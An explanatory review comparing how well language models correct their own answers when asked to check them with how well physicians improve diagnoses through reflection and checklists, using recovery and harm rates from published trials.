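# How well AI self-critique catches its own errors, compared with physicians reviewing their own diagnoses

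## What counts as self-review, and how is its effect measured?

Self-review is a second look at an answer by the person or model that gave it. Physicians do it when they go back over a diagnosis before acting on it. AI models do it when a user asks them to check their work, or when developers build that request into software that runs unsupervised. Self-review is meant to remove errors, but it can also introduce them, so measuring its effect means counting both the errors removed and those introduced.

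Mamede and Schmidt, in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, describe a 48-year-old man who comes to an emergency department after sudden coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness on the stairs. He has had two similar attacks in the past month, both during exertion, and each ended within hours. He smoked heavily for about 20 years. He is wheezing, but his chest X-ray is clear. A physician might first diagnose asthma. On reviewing the case, the physician would find that the wheeze and the attacks after exercise fit asthma, but the patient's age and lack of allergies do not. The smoking suggests chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. A pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, could also explain the breathlessness. The physician then ranks the possible diagnoses and either keeps asthma as the diagnosis or changes it. A medical student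 who worked through this exercise kept asthma first and ranked pulmonary embolism second.

The AI counterpart involves a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, then trained further to answer questions. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a word problem about a party. The hostess needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests stay away. She has invited 16 people, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter twice and answered $18. The next prompt read: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model's explanation of its mistake was muddled, since it rejected the figure of 0.75 given in the problem, but its new answer, $24, was correct.

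In another case, the same prompt led GPT-3.5 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The question was how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 first answered $75. Its review added that four yogurts last two days, then halved the total, which already accounted for this, and gave $37.50.

In self-critique, a model states what is wrong with its own output; self-correction is that critique followed by a revised answer. Huang and colleagues prompted the model twice after its first answer, once for the problems and once for an improved answer. A poor critique can still lead to a good correction, as in the gift bag example.

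Both word problems come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score models. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. That working often includes checks and revisions, so a model may already have done some review before researchers ask it to review its final answer.

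A physician's self-review should catch diagnostic errors. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine define these as failures to explain the patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to communicate that explanation to the patient (Yen, Epling and colleagues, *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, 2026). In a Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 adults admitted to internal medicine wards in 2022. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients (15%), 43 of whom came to harm. Rates vary considerably by setting, and Yen and colleagues put the figure for US outpatients at about 5%. Most experiments on self-review use a narrower standard. They ask physicians to diagnose written cases and score the answers against the confirmed diagnoses, leaving out timing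 and communication.

### With and without new information

Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for when a model revises its answer using only its own abilities. The model gets no external feedback, which is information from outside the reviewer, such as a test result, a retrieved document, the output of a tool like a calculator, another reviewer's opinion, or being told whether the first answer was right.

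The nearest medical equivalent is an experiment by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, in *Think Twice*. They recruited 167 physicians in Bern who had just sat the Swiss internal medicine exam. Each physician read a written case, quickly wrote down a diagnosis, then saw the same case again and gave a final diagnosis. Some had to list findings for or against their first diagnosis, and one group got no guidance. The patient's story and test results stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the physician's own rethinking.

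In the Swiss ward records, clinicians had failed to consider the correct diagnosis in 40 of the 52 patients with an error, and had failed to order appropriate tests in 31. Rethinking a case might lead a clinician to consider the missed diagnosis. It might also prompt someone to order a missing test, but it cannot supply the result.

External feedback can enter an experiment unnoticed. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. The model never saw the correct answer, but it had to try again only when it was wrong, which is useful feedback. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, one round of review lowered accuracy to 91.5%.

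Outside information can also mislead. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had two small models solve the same 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing the other model's worked solution. The accuracy of Llama 3.2, the stronger model, fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

Whether a reviewer can return to the original evidence also matters. Mamede and colleagues cite earlier work in which reflection improved diagnoses when physicians could re-examine the case, but not when they could not. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports a similar contrast in speech recognition. When models corrected their own drafts from the text alone, they broke between 12.8% and 31.9% of transcripts that had contained no errors, depending on the collection of speech. With the audio, they broke between 1.0% and 2.6%. Some of these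 percentages are based on few error-free transcripts, and a mere change of spelling could count as a break, but the gap is wide. The recording adds no new evidence, since the transcript came from it, but it gives the reviewer something to check the draft against.

### Four outcomes and one formula

If each answer is simply right or wrong, a second look can end in four ways.

| | Right after the second look | Wrong after the second look |
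|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | stays right | becomes wrong (a harm) |
| **Wrong at first** | becomes right (a recovery) | stays wrong |

Self-review changes the score only through recoveries (wrong answers made right) and harms (right answers made wrong). Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, counted both among students who had to generate alternatives to their first diagnosis. There were 30 recoveries and 40 harms, so the students would have done slightly better on these cases by keeping their first diagnoses.

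Raw counts like these depend on how many right and wrong answers the reviewer started with. Two rates take that into account. The recovery rate, R, is the share of initially wrong answers that the second look makes right. The harm rate, H, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Write A for the initial accuracy. Wrong answers then make up a share 1 − A of the total, and a fraction R of them turn right; right answers make up a share A, and a fraction H of them turn wrong. The difference is the net change in accuracy, in the form that Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applies to 29 language models:

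net change = (1 − A)R − A·H

A second look pays when this is above zero, that is, when (1 − A)R is greater than A·H. Dividing both sides by H and by 1 − A (neither of which may be zero) gives the break-even condition:

R/H > A/(1 − A)

The right-hand side is the odds that the first answer was correct. If three in four answers are initially correct, the odds are 3 to 1, so the recovery rate must be more than three times the harm rate for review to raise the score. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times the harm rate. Reitich points out that, at that accuracy, a reviewer that makes more than one in 19 correct answers wrong will lower the score even if it fixes every error.

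Take a reviewer who recovers 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, and give it 1,000 cases.

| Initial accuracy | Wrong at first | Recoveries | Right at first | Harms | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 80 | 600 | 30 | +50 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 800 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 900 | 45 | −25 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows and is four times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. Review raises accuracy on the hard set, where 400 answers are wrong. It lowers accuracy on the easy set, where only 100 answers are wrong and 900 right answers could be spoiled. At these two rates, review helps when initial accuracy is below 80% and hurts when it is above 80%. So the same physician or model can help on hard cases and hurt on easy ones with no change in skill, and an average over a mixed set can hide both effects.

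Published accuracies often leave the two rates unknown. Reitich converted the GPT-4 percentages into counts and found that 191 of 200 answers were right before the review and 183 after it, so harms outnumbered recoveries by eight. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of them, and correspondingly spoiled from eight to 17 right answers. Finding the actual numbers requires a record of each answer before and after the review. In the version guided by the answer key, the procedure left right answers unchanged, so the harm rate was zero by design and the gain from 191 to 195 must have come from four recoveries.

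### The rates can move too

The worked example holds R and H fixed while A changes, but for real reviewers they can change with A. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested how well three models repaired their own errors without outside help. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model that got 94% of answers right, repaired only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. One plausible reason is that the mistakes a strong model still makes are the hardest for it to detect. A lower recovery rate makes the break-even condition stricter. At 94% accuracy and a 16.7% recovery rate, self-review lowers a model's accuracy if it spoils more than about 1% of its right answers.

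The effect of self-review depends at least as much on the task as on the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes for several newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, where anyone can test an answer by putting the values in. Claude Haiku started at about 76% accuracy, repaired nearly three quarters of its errors and spoiled none of its right answers. On a harder task, multiple-choice questions from the reasoning benchmark BBEH, it started at 35%, which is low enough for even a mediocre review to raise accuracy. But the harm rate rose from zero to about 38% of its right answers, while it repaired about 20% of its wrong ones, so accuracy fell by half a point.

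Physicians show both patterns. Mamede and Schmidt report that structured reflection raised the accuracy of internal medicine residents by more than 35% on complex cases and made no difference on simple ones, which is roughly what the formula would suggest for people who seldom abandon a correct diagnosis. Reflection helped medical students on simple cases, but on complex ones they did worse than when they answered by intuition. Fixed rates cannot produce that result, because a lower starting accuracy would then always favour the second look. The students' rates must have differed between the two kinds of case, and Mamede and Schmidt's account suggests that this is because the value of reflection depends on how hard the problem is relative to what the clinician knows. A resident who returns to a difficult case may recognise a finding they had missed, while a student may not know what the same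 finding means.

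## Does reflecting on a diagnosis make physicians more accurate?

Reflection can make physicians more accurate on difficult written cases, but the gains range from large to none. Most trials don't establish whether reflection caused the gains or whether any second attempt would have helped as much.

Most of the favourable evidence concerns deliberate reflection, the exercise in the previous section's asthma case. Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who had studied it for about 15 years by 2022, acknowledge that most of the research on it comes from their own programme.

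### How deliberate reflection works

The physician goes through a written case in this order:

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that ought to be there if the diagnosis were right, but are missing.
5. Write down another diagnosis that could be true if the first is wrong, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it and for any further candidates.
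6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

A casual reread would probably leave out step 4. For asthma, the student noted that someone having an attack usually breathes out slowly and uses extra muscles to breathe, but the record mentioned neither. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the missing findings included phlegm and a persistent cough. For a clot in the lung, they included coughing up blood and a recent reason for a clot to form, such as a period of immobility.

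The procedure is based on the idea that physicians remember each disease as an "illness script", a pattern of signs and symptoms. A few cues are enough to bring a script to mind, often within minutes of meeting the patient, and the physician may then look no further. Writing down the findings that do not fit draws attention to ones the physician overlooked, which can bring a different script to mind. By this reasoning, the order of the steps matters because physicians have to use the evidence against the first diagnosis to come up with new ones.

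### Trials in which reflection helped

In an early test, *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) gave 16 cases to 42 internal medicine residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) in north-eastern Brazil. Reflection improved the diagnosis of complex cases but made no difference on simple ones. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, a literature review by Mamede and Schmidt (2017), put the gain on complex cases in this trial and a later one at close to 40% or more. This gain is relative, so a rise in score from 0.40 to 0.56 would count as 40%.

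Mamede's group then tried to cause errors and correct them through reflection. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) studied availability bias, the tendency to judge a diagnosis more likely because it comes easily to mind. First, 36 residents in Rotterdam evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different correct diagnoses. Finally, the residents went back to those four and reflected on them. The scores below are out of 4.

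| | Look-alike cases, quick diagnosis | Other cases, quick diagnosis | Look-alike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-year residents** | 2.03 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| **Second-year residents** | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents showed the bias. They did worse on the look-alikes than on the other cases, and gave the diagnosis from the first phase twice as often when they had recently seen it. Reflection restored most of their lost accuracy. But the first-year residents, who showed no sign of the bias, also improved when they reflected, so reflection must have done more than remove bias. No group diagnosed the look-alikes a second time without reflecting, so some of the improvement may have come simply from answering again at a slower pace.

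A follow-up, *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, used a more everyday source of bias. In it, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what looked like a separate study, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled that disease and 0.70 on cases resembling the other. According to Mamede and Schmidt, deliberate reflection returned performance to the level of people who had not had the biasing experience.

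In the Bern experiment, *Think Twice*, Mamede and colleagues used difficult cases instead of planting errors. They picked eight on which residents in earlier studies had scored only about 0.3 to 0.4 out of 1, so that physicians would make plenty of mistakes to correct. The cases included coeliac disease, vitamin B12 deficiency and an infection of the heart's inner lining. Two internists, who did not know which instructions each physician had received, gave one point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26.

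| Task on the second look | First score | Final score | Time on second look (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose again, no guidance | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| List findings for the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |

Accuracy rose most among physicians who looked for evidence supporting their initial diagnosis, although Mamede and colleagues had expected contrary evidence to help most. The differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. Across 167 physicians and eight cases, the overall rise amounted to about 53 extra correct diagnoses out of some 1,340, or four in every hundred.

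Every group in Bern took a second look, so we cannot tell whether the gain came from reflecting, from the extra minute or two, or from answering a second time. The low starting score also made a gain easy to achieve. By the formula in the previous section, physicians could have been twice as likely to change a given right answer to a wrong one as to fix a given wrong answer, and still have raised their score. The average scores do not show how many diagnoses they changed in either direction.

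### Trials in which it did little or nothing

If haste causes diagnostic errors, asking physicians to slow down should prevent some of them. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) told some residents to be careful, thorough and reflective, and others to answer as quickly as possible. The first group spent 30% longer on each case and was no more accurate. In their 2017 review, Mamede and Schmidt object that the extra time was only about 20 seconds per case, hardly enough for reflection. The residents in that group also had no first diagnosis to review, because they were told to be careful from the start.

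In a larger experiment in 2011 and 2012, researchers randomly assigned 393 medical students, trainees and senior physicians either to trust their first impressions or to follow a set procedure. The second group listed the most likely diagnoses and wrote down which features of the case each one did and did not explain before deciding. The two groups were about equally accurate. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with nearly the same design, the more reflective approach had led to more accurate diagnoses.

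Mamede and Schmidt reply that this was not deliberate reflection, because the participants had to name competing diagnoses at the start, which left little room for contrary evidence to suggest a new one. They made this argument after the result was known, and they agree that researchers still need to test how much such variations in the instructions matter. The argument has some independent support from two experiments, described in their 2017 review, on reading electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Students did better when they guessed first and then checked the features than when they listed the features first.

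The remaining two trials are the most informative about changes of mind. In the first, 47 residents in Hamilton, Ontario, diagnosed 16 written cases under time pressure. The researchers then asked them to reconsider every diagnosis, but let them choose which ones to revise and how. Half could reread the whole case, while the rest saw only the main complaint and a photograph of the patient. The residents spent an average of 97 seconds reading each case the first time and 17 seconds on the second pass.

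The residents revised 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%), and the number that earned full marks rose from 309 to 322. They revised only about six fully correct diagnoses, so revising did little harm, but they also left most of their errors unchanged. They revised 28 of the 158 completely wrong diagnoses, and many of the replacements were also wrong. Residents who could reread the case made more revisions but were no more accurate.

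Lambe and colleagues ran the second trial, in which students made 30 recoveries and 40 harms. They gave four cases to 186 fourth- and fifth-year medical students in Dublin. A control group wrote down only a first impression. The others filled in a reflection table that asked for either two or six alternative diagnoses, though those asked for six gave only three on average. The reflecting students were right in about 42% of cases and the control group in 47%, a difference that chance could explain.

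Both papers give enough detail to roughly estimate the recovery and harm rates. The estimates below for Hamilton count a partly correct diagnosis as wrong.

| | Hamilton residents | Dublin students |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses reviewed | 745 | about 410 |
| Right at first | 41% | about 47% |
| Changed | 8% | 17% |
| Recoveries | 13 to 19 | 30 |
| Harms | 6 at most | 40 |
| Recovery rate | 3 to 4% | about 14% |
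| Harm rate | 2% at most | about 20% |

The students corrected a much larger share of their errors than the residents did, but their overall accuracy still fell because they abandoned about one in five of their correct diagnoses. The Dublin figures are approximate. Students asked for six alternatives corrected 14 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 14 correct ones, yet their average score fell from 0.45 to 0.41. Some may have run out of time before writing a final diagnosis, which would lower the score without counting as a change of mind.

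### What the pooled estimate means

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, found 44 studies published between 2000 and 2016 that tested ways to improve physicians' or students' diagnostic thinking. They pooled the results on guided reflection and found an effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52).

This kind of effect size is normally the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Researchers can use it to combine trials that used different tests. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.38 means that the average physician who reflected did better than about 65% of those who did not. The ends of the interval correspond to about 59% and 70%, and no effect would correspond to 50%.

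How much a gain of 0.38 standard deviations raises the percentage of correct diagnoses depends on how widely scores vary. In Dublin, where scores varied widely because each student had four cases, the gain would be nine or ten percentage points. In Bern, where the published intervals imply a narrower spread, it would be about six. Mamede and colleagues found a rise of four points in Bern, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is towards the bottom of the pooled range.

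The interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, so an individual trial's result can fall well outside it. The search also ended too early to include the Dublin or Bern results.

Prakash and colleagues could not pool the studies of strategies other than reflection, such as workshops, checklists, feedback and instructions to think analytically, because the studies had methodological problems. They consider immediate feedback and worked examples of reflection promising, but say the effectiveness of the other strategies is unknown. They ask for better methods in future trials.

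### Why the trials disagree

Case difficulty strongly affects whether reflection helps within a single trial, but it does not explain why some trials found a benefit and others did not. The Brazilian residents improved only on complex cases. In their 2017 review, Mamede and Schmidt describe a similar pattern in data from the US certification exam in internal medicine. More time was associated with more correct answers on complex questions, while quicker answers tended to be right on simple ones. Abler residents gained from extra time on both. However, the Hamilton residents got full marks on only 41% of their first diagnoses, and the Dublin students were right less than half the time, so both groups had plenty of errors to find. Mamede and colleagues concede that difficulty cannot account for the conflicting results.

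Planted errors probably make reflection look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. A resident who has just been misled by a Wikipedia entry may well know the right disease, and reviewing the case carefully can help them recall it. A resident who never learned to recognise the disease cannot recall it. A later section covers the dispute over how many errors in practice are made by physicians who know the right disease but miss it. Planted errors cannot fully explain the benefit, though, because without them reflection still helped in Brazil and accuracy still rose in Bern.

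Who chooses the cases to revise seems to affect both how many errors physicians correct and how many correct diagnoses they change. The Hamilton residents chose for themselves and rarely revised a correct diagnosis. The few diagnoses they revised improved on average from 0.64 to 0.90 out of 2. In Dublin the researchers made students reflect on every case, and the students changed twice as large a share of their answers, more often for the worse. Compulsory reflection covers errors that physicians would never have chosen to revisit, but it also makes them reconsider every correct diagnosis. The two trials also differed in expertise, time and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

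Inexperience explains part of the Dublin result. As the previous section described, reflection has made students worse on complex cases while helping residents. But Mamede and Schmidt cite trials in which it helped final-year students diagnose skin lesions and fourth-year students in a practical clinical exam. In Dublin, students who reflected listed the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases but chose it in only about 42%. Listing several diagnoses gives more chances of including the right one. But the students knew enough to think of the disease and too little to prefer it over the alternatives, and the procedure did not compensate for that. Lambe and colleagues suggest that novices may also gain less from being told to reason analytically because they already do so when asked for a first impression.

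The choice of comparison may matter more than any of this. The trials with the largest gains compared deliberate reflection with a fast, intuitive diagnosis, so they can't separate the effect of the structured procedure from that of several more minutes and, often, a second reading of the case. In the Bern trial, one group simply looked again, and any advantage of the structured versions over this was too small for the trial to detect. In their 2022 essay, Mamede and Schmidt list the comparison problem among the unresolved issues and accept that there may be quicker alternatives to their procedure.

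A longer and more demanding exercise might well have helped the Bern physicians more. They did not have to come up with alternative diagnoses, and they spent about two minutes on the second look, while earlier participants had spent five to seven on the full procedure. But the Dublin students did have to generate alternatives, with up to 15 minutes per case, and it did not make them more accurate. A fairer test would give two groups of qualified physicians the same cases and the same total time, have only one group use the full procedure, and report every change of diagnosis.

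### From written cases to patients

As of 2022, according to Mamede and Schmidt, researchers had studied deliberate reflection only with written cases that include all the information needed for the diagnosis. On a ward, the physician has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. Reflection could be more valuable there if it prompts a useful test, but it could also lead to needless tests and false alarms, and trials on written cases don't measure either effect.

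*Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* covers 12,400 simulated cases that 1,066 first- and second-year medical students completed between August 2021 and November 2024. The students had to list possible diagnoses and order tests themselves, and they misdiagnosed about 20% of the cases. They spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the patient's history in cases they diagnosed correctly and 6.2 minutes in cases they got wrong, and they returned to the history more often in the correct cases. This fits the idea that returning to the evidence helps. But the students chose whether to go back, and conscientious students probably both reread more and know more, so the rereading itself may not explain their accuracy.

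Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) pooled 26 studies in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* and found that the tools improved accuracy slightly.

Time is the practical obstacle to reflection. At five to seven minutes a case, a physician who saw 20 patients in a day would need around two extra hours to reflect on all of them, and Mamede and colleagues consider the full procedure too slow for real settings. Even a two-minute second look at each case would add 40 minutes. In an editorial on the 2010 trial, Stephen Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" (quoted in Reuters Health, *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). But physicians who reflect selectively first have to identify the doubtful diagnoses, and the Hamilton residents, who could choose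 which cases to revisit, left more than four in five of their completely wrong answers unchanged.

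## Do debiasing checklists reduce diagnostic error?

In most trials, debiasing checklists have not reduced diagnostic error. Content checklists have reduced it more often, mainly on difficult cases, but almost all the evidence comes from written cases, test readings and simulators. Both kinds take far less time than deliberate reflection, so they would be easier to fit into a working day.

In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) trace checklists to 1935, when a Boeing bomber crashed because its pilot forgot to release a lock. Surgeons later adopted a 19-item checklist, and surgical deaths fell by half in an international project. Ely and colleagues proposed checklists for diagnosis but stressed that nobody had formally tested them.

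### The two kinds of checklist

A debiasing checklist consists of prompts that apply to any disease. Ely and colleagues drew up one that physicians use to pause and ask themselves questions such as "Was I comprehensive?" and "What is the worst-case scenario?" Physicians also consider whether a bias might have affected their judgement and whether the diagnosis can wait.

A content checklist is specific to a complaint or test. For a fast heartbeat, Ely and colleagues list nearly 30 possible causes, including anxiety, anaemia, an overactive thyroid and a clot in the lung. Symbols mark the causes that are dangerous to miss and those that physicians often miss. Other content checklists name features to examine. A typical one for electrocardiograms covers the heart's rate and rhythm, the direction of its electrical activity, the intervals between waves, and signs of thickened muscle or poor blood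 supply.

Ely used the lists of causes in his own clinic for two years. In one case, a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease remained breathless after treatment for wheezing. The list for breathlessness prompted a blood test and then a scan, which showed clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues warn against giving this case much weight, because many other checklist reviews changed nothing, and many led to further tests that came back negative.

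Physicians can also train in cognitive forcing, which means following rules that make them stop and consider an alternative. The term comes from design. For example, a cash machine may hold back the money until the customer removes the card, so that customers don't forget it. A medical rule might be to look for a second injury after finding the first. It is hard to tell whether a physician has really considered an alternative, though, whereas a cash machine can detect whether the card is still in the slot.

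### Tests of general debiasing

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested debiasing training on 191 final-year medical students in Hamilton, Ontario. A 90-minute seminar taught 145 of them about two biases: availability bias and "search satisficing", the tendency to stop looking after finding one diagnosis. The students learned to monitor their thinking, notice when a bias might be affecting it and try to counter it. They then practised on cases and received feedback. The other 46 students spent the time on private study.

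More than three weeks later, the students took an exam that included six cases designed to test the training. Two cases had two correct diagnoses, such as a heart attack together with an irregular heart rhythm. Two had an uncommon diagnosis that looked like a common one, such as a lung abscess resembling pneumonia. The last two had a single diagnosis, to catch students who searched too much.

| | Trained | Untrained |
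|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

All these differences could be due to chance. In both groups, students reported a non-existent second diagnosis more often than they searched for a real one. A rule to keep looking could therefore have added errors if students had followed it more closely.

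Sherbino and colleagues did not assign students to the training at random. Eight successive groups received it, and the next three did not. The trial's sample was also too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. A single seminar may be too little to change how someone thinks several weeks later.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, avoided the delay by giving people a reminder while they worked. Physicians using their mnemonic, SLOW, check whether they are *sure*, *look* at what is lacking and whether the data link together, and consider what would follow if the *opposite* were true and what the *worst* case is. Doctors and students worked online through ten cases, each designed to trigger a bias. Those who used SLOW got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those who did not.

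Of the 300 people who signed up, 76 gave usable answers. The researchers wanted 168, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The mnemonic also did little to slow people down. Users took about 25 minutes on the cases and non-users about 23, a difference that could be due to chance.

O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 doctors and students, most of them using SLOW, to talk through the cases aloud. The users liked SLOW and felt that it made them more careful and accurate, though the trial gave no evidence that it improved accuracy. Their plans for the patient sometimes became safer even when the diagnosis stayed wrong, a benefit that would not show up in a score for diagnosis alone.

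One debiasing checklist, a mnemonic called TWED, has produced a clear gain. It prompts physicians to consider threats to life or limb, other diagnoses, the evidence, and factors such as tiredness. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who used TWED on five cases scored 18.5 out of 50, compared with 12.5 for those who did not. A similar study with ten cases found no improvement.

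If debiasing works at all, it should work on cases designed to mislead. An experiment published in 2019 tested this with 61 trainees, 40 in their first year after medical school and 21 near the end of specialist training. Each interpreted 20 electrocardiograms, half of which came with a description meant to mislead. Some descriptions suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Other tracings showed more than one problem, so a trainee might stop after finding the first. The trainees then checked each interpretation using a debiasing checklist, a content checklist or a general instruction to review it carefully.

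The misleading cases led to more errors, as intended. Trainees averaged 0.67 errors on the ordinary tracings, 1.08 on those with a wrong suggestion and 1.82 on those with several problems. Neither checklist clearly reduced errors, and the debiasing checklist gave no advantage on the misleading cases, even though the trainees had just learned about the biases involved. Across all three groups, trainees changed only 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%). The changed interpretations averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after.

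The trainees had practised with their checklists beforehand, so some may have applied the items during their first reading. That could hide an effect on revisions, but any benefit would still have lowered the final number of errors. The researchers also note that the same content checklist helped in an earlier experiment, which used harder tracings with almost three times as many errors to find.

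A later experiment in Rotterdam included normal electrocardiograms, on which a checklist might raise false alarms. First-year trainees in general practice interpreted nine tracings without help, then interpreted the same nine a week later with either a debiasing or a content checklist. Average accuracy was 0.55 without a checklist, 0.61 with the debiasing checklist, and 0.63 with the content checklist. The overall rise could be due to chance. Accuracy on the normal tracings did not fall.

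Every trainee in Rotterdam used a checklist the second time, so any improvement may have come from seeing the tracings again. They also worked faster in the second week, which suggests practice played a part. With a checklist, the more confident trainees were more often the more accurate ones, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed.

### A list with or without the right diagnosis

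In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of thinking about alternative diagnoses from the effect of being given them. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness. An actor played all six in short videos, and the students could choose from 30 tests, including X-rays, heart sounds and the patient's history.

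The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. Thirty received no help and simply gave a diagnosis. Another 31 had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The remaining 29 did the same but also received a checklist of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. The checklist included the correct diagnosis for only three of each student's six patients, and the researchers had warned the students that it might be missing.

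| | Accuracy | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.49 | not recorded | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 0.53 | 0.69 | 65 | 3:28 |
| Checklist with the right diagnosis | 0.75 | 0.89 | 73 | 3:52 |
| Checklist without it | 0.43 | 0.66 | 68 | 4:20 |

The prompt made little difference to accuracy, while the checklist that included the correct diagnosis raised it by 26 percentage points. That checklist made students more likely to write down the correct diagnosis, but they listed between three and four diagnoses on average with or without a checklist.

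Students who received only the prompt wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases and chose it in 53%, about three-quarters of the cases in which they had thought of it. If students with the complete checklist had been only as likely to choose the right diagnosis once they had thought of it, their accuracy would have been about 68%. So roughly 15 of the 22 points they gained over the prompt group came from thinking of the right diagnosis more often, and the rest from being more likely to choose it when they did.

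When the checklist omitted the right diagnosis, students scored six points lower than those with no help. Chance could easily explain this, but a real loss is also possible. Kämmer and colleagues question the whole approach because no checklist can include every relevant disease.

How much this matters depends on how often the checklist omits the correct diagnosis. If accuracy rises by 26 points when the list includes the diagnosis and falls by six when it does not, a checklist would raise average accuracy as long as it included the correct diagnosis in about one case in five. With the least favourable values in the published intervals, a gain of 11 points and a loss of 15, it would need to include the diagnosis in nearly three cases in five. Ely and colleagues aimed for lists that covered at least 99% of patients with each complaint. A list that came close to that would probably help students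 on average, although the patients it failed would be those with unusual diseases.

Both versions of the checklist made students more confident. With the incomplete version, they were nine points more confident than with no help, but no more accurate and possibly less so. Physicians who feel surer of a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. Kämmer and colleagues found no clear change in how well students' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, but with only six cases per student, they had little chance of detecting one.

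The students had the checklist from the start, so the study did not test self-review, and its results include no recovery or harm rates. The cases were also typical examples of common emergencies. Experienced physicians would probably have thought of the right diagnosis without help more often than the students did, so the checklist would have helped them less.

### Going back to the evidence

Some content checklists tell physicians what to examine and leave them to work out the diagnosis. Sibbald, de Bruin and Cavalcanti (2013) tested one of these with 191 internal medicine residents in *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis*. The residents examined a simulator that reproduces the signs of heart disease and gave a diagnosis. They then reviewed their diagnosis using a checklist of the main parts of a heart examination. Half could examine the simulator again during the review,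 and the other half had to rely on memory.

Diagnostic accuracy rose from 46% to 51% after residents used the checklist, but only those who could re-examine the simulator benefited. They also became slightly more confident, while those who could not re-examine became slightly less confident. Re-examining did not make the findings they reported more accurate, so it may have helped them interpret what they had already found rather than catch what they had missed or misheard.

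Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, used eye tracking to see what people do during this kind of review. Sixteen cardiology residents interpreted 12 difficult electrocardiograms, then checked each interpretation with the tracing still in view. They had a checklist of features for half of the tracings and only an instruction to check their interpretation for the other half.

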